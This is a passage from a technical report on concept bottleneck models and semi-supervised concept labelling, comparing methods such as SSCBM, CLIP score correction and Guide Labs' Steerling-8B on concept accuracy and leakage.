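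The other approach also uses the labels during training. It assigns one unit to each factor, so the units' names are known in advance, and adds a loss that penalizes the difference between each unit's score and the label. With 100 labelled images, this approach used 90 for the loss and 10 to choose between the trained models. It beat selection alone in 70.5% of trials. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, an encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than models that also used unlabelled images.

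Locatello and colleagues then degraded the labels by rounding them to at most five values, giving each one a 10% chance of being random, or labelling only two randomly chosen factors. None of these changes worsened the results much. With 100 images, training with labels still beat selection in 64.8% of trials with rounded labels and 67.5% with noisy ones, but the two approaches did equally well when only two factors had labels. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

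That advice may not hold as well for bird photographs. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but CUB's majority vote mislabels every female grosbeak in the same way. The researchers also drew each factor independently, whereas red breasts and black backs usually occur together.

The labels did reduce one kind of leakage. As the researchers gave the label loss more weight, each unit carried less information about factors other than its own. However, the standard version of the experiment had labels for every factor in each labelled image, so it doesn't show whether a unit would also ignore unlabelled properties.

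### Spreading a few labels across a dataset

Concept-based models can use a few labels to guess the missing ones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a concept embedding model (CEM). Every training image has a task label, but only some have concept labels. For each of the others, their method, SSCBM, makes two guesses about the concepts:

- It finds the labelled images with the most similar features and averages their concept labels, giving closer matches more weight.
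- It compares each concept's vector with the image features at every location, averages the similarities, and counts the concept as present if the average exceeds a threshold.

An extra loss penalises disagreement between the two guesses. The method uses the second guess because models trained only on the first often based their concept scores on irrelevant parts of the image.

The table compares SSCBM with a CEM that had all the concept labels. WBCAtt contains images of white blood cells. Each cell gives concept accuracy, then task accuracy:

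| Dataset | One labelled image per class | 10% labelled | 20% labelled | CEM, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 89.0% / 66.7% | 90.9% / 67.7% | 92.1% / 70.1% | 96.4% / 79.8% |
| AwA2 | 85.1% / 89.0% | 96.5% / 89.8% | 96.8% / 90.4% | 95.9% / 87.0% |
| WBCAtt | 91.5% / 99.1% | 94.0% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 99.7% | 95.3% / 99.7% |
| Derm7pt | 66.6% / 66.8% | 73.7% / 70.1% | 76.5% / 74.6% | 77.2% / 75.9% |

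With 10% of images labelled, SSCBM's concept accuracy was on average only 2.4 points below that of a CEM trained on fully labelled images, but its species accuracy on CUB was 12 points lower. If the models used the usual 112 bird concepts, SSCBM made about ten concept mistakes per bird and the CEM about four.

The results with one labelled image per class are striking, especially on WBCAtt, which has five classes and so needed only five labelled images. The CUB results, though, may make the problem look easier than it is. If Hu and colleagues used the usual majority-vote labels, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a developer could copy the labels from one photograph to all the others of that species.

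How the method uses the labels also matters. With five labelled images on WBCAtt, removing the location-based guess lowered concept accuracy from 91.5% to 57.8%, but task accuracy stayed above 99%, so one could not have detected the drop from task accuracy alone. On CUB, concept accuracy without the guess was about 81% whether one or five photographs per species had labels.

### Correcting an AI model's labels

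People can also use a few labels to correct an AI model's scores. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* that CLIP tends to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts. A mostly red bird may get high scores for "red wing" and "red eye" as well as "red breast". Their method adds a learned correction to each CLIP score. One loss fits the corrected scores to human labels where they exist, and a contrastive loss makes the scores similar within a class and different between classes.

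| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Share of available concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 30% | 24.4% → 63.5% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| RIVAL | 8 | 0.1% | 58.9% → 77.5% | 95.6% → 98.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 1.4% | 49.0% → 81.1% | 90.1% → 93.2% |

The average gain in concept accuracy is 29.95 points, but the largest gain came on CUB, where the method used nearly a third of the labels. That meant labelling nine photographs of each of 200 species for 312 concepts, or about 560,000 judgements. RIVAL and AwA2 are better evidence that a small share of the labels can help.

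These concept accuracies aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who measure the percentage of yes-or-no answers that are correct. By that measure, CLIP's 24.4% would be much worse than random guessing, so Selvaraj and colleagues probably measured something stricter.

When fine-tuned on the same human labels, LaBo reached similar task accuracy but lower concept accuracy. The gap in concept accuracy was greatest when labels were scarce.

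More labels for the existing concepts could not fix some of the remaining errors. The corrected model misidentified 27 of 30 California gulls, often as western gulls, because the human labels for the two species were nearly identical. Selvaraj and colleagues added 128 phrases from LaBo's vocabulary for four easily confused species and retrained the classifier. Errors on California gulls fell to 14, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.6%. CLIP scored the new phrases without human correction, so only some of the final model's concepts had been checked.

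### Combining labelled and self-discovered concepts

A model can also learn the additional concepts itself. Sawada and Nakamura proposed such a design in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022). In a bird classifier, labelled units might encode breast and belly colour while unlabelled units learn whatever else distinguishes the species, such as bill shape. The risk is that the unlabelled units also learn breast colour, or identify the species on their own, as the second unit does in the "lamp on" solution.

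The strictest safeguard is to keep the unlabelled units out of the prediction. In GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues use them only to help reconstruct the image, and the label predictor receives only the named concepts. This prevents the unlabelled units from taking over the prediction, but the predictor may then lack information that the task needs.

Concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, let both labelled and unlabelled concepts affect the output. An orthogonality loss pushes the vectors for unlabelled concepts to be at right angles to those for labelled ones, with the aim of making the unlabelled part hold different information. But concepts with vectors at right angles can still be active on the same inputs. An unlabelled unit that is active exactly when the bird has a red breast duplicates the red-breast label, whatever direction its vector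 points in.

Developers can measure how much each part contributes if the model's output is a sum. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* writes the score for a possible next word, or more precisely a token y, as:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual that no concept accounts for. The sum is exact because the model builds its final internal state by adding concept vectors, each multiplied by its activation, and then applies a linear output layer. Each concept's contribution is its activation times the match between its vector and the token.

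Suppose the score for "finch" is 5.0, with 3.0 (60%) from labelled concepts, 1.5 (30%) from discovered ones and 0.5 (10%) from the residual. These shares are net, so they can hide large contributions that partly cancel. The 3.0, for example, could be the sum of +8 and −5. A contribution also affects the choice of word only if it differs between words, because adding 3.0 to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

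### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI developer, has applied this mixed design to an eight-billion-parameter language model. According to *Steerling-8B*, the February 2026 release announcement, the company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes the model's three parts: about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 discovered concepts, and a residual.

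Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that the design removes the direct path from the network's internal state to its output, so that predictions go through the concept layer. Predictions can still bypass the concepts through the residual, so the residual's share of the prediction is important.

AI models supplied the labels for Steerling-8B in very large numbers, so it does not test how far a few human labels can go. A language model tagged a sample of documents, and Guide Labs merged hundreds of millions of tags into the list of concepts. A smaller model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text in chunks, which were about 150 tokens long for web text.

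These labels are less precise than the labels on a photograph. A chunk labelled "dessert" mentions dessert somewhere, but the label doesn't indicate which words. During training, the model gets credit for the concept if any token in the chunk activates it. The labels also never mark a concept as absent, so a chunk without the "dessert" label may still be about dessert.

To test the names, Guide Labs showed nine annotators lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted each list. The AI-written names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and the higher-scoring of two kinds of deliberately wrong name averaged 2.72.

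These results support the choice of names, but they concern words in labelled text, not the units in Steerling-8B. To evaluate the units, Guide Labs relies largely on its own metrics, including one in which a language model judges whether the words a concept promotes match its name. On these metrics, concepts became more accurate as the company trained models with more computing power, and the residual's share of the prediction fell. The labelled concepts didn't necessarily contribute more, though, because the discovered concepts could account for the difference.

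According to the company's own figures, the loss of efficiency is small and stays the same as scale increases. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

An exact sum doesn't prevent leakage either. In Guide Labs' example, if the "sports" concept also encodes gender, the reported contribution will still be numerically correct, but the name will describe only part of what the concept contributes. Guide Labs also criticises methods that interpret a network after training, because the network's activity can be divided up in infinitely many ways. Fixing the list of labelled concepts in advance addresses this problem for those concepts, but nothing comparable ties the 100,000 discovered concepts to particular meanings.

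### What a small set of labels can and can't fix

A few labels are often enough to name a unit or match it to a human concept, because they only have to show which unit best separates images with the concept from images without it. Measuring how well the unit separates them takes more labels. If it correctly classifies 90 of 100 labelled photographs, the standard error of its 90% accuracy is 3 percentage points. Measuring leakage usually takes still more labels, because the estimates depend on trained classifiers or on the distribution of the scores.

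How much labels reduce leakage depends on which concepts they cover as well as how many there are. In the lamp example, more labels for the top switch would not change the second unit. Marconato and colleagues argue that extra labels for the same concepts can increase leakage. If red breasts and black backs usually occur together, a unit that detects red breasts more accurately also reveals more about the back. This report doesn't count that as leakage, because the true value of "red breast" gives the same information. Still, labelling more red breasts does little to keep other information out of a soft score.

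Concept labels alone may not determine the rule that turns concepts into predictions. Suppose every photograph has labels for both switches, but none shows both switches up. Even with a perfect extractor, the label predictor could give either answer for that combination. Bortolotti and colleagues found the same problem with digits, where complete concept labels weren't enough for kinds of pairs missing from training. More labelled photographs of the other three combinations won't help, but someone could teach the label predictor, without a photograph, that the lamp is off when both switches are up.
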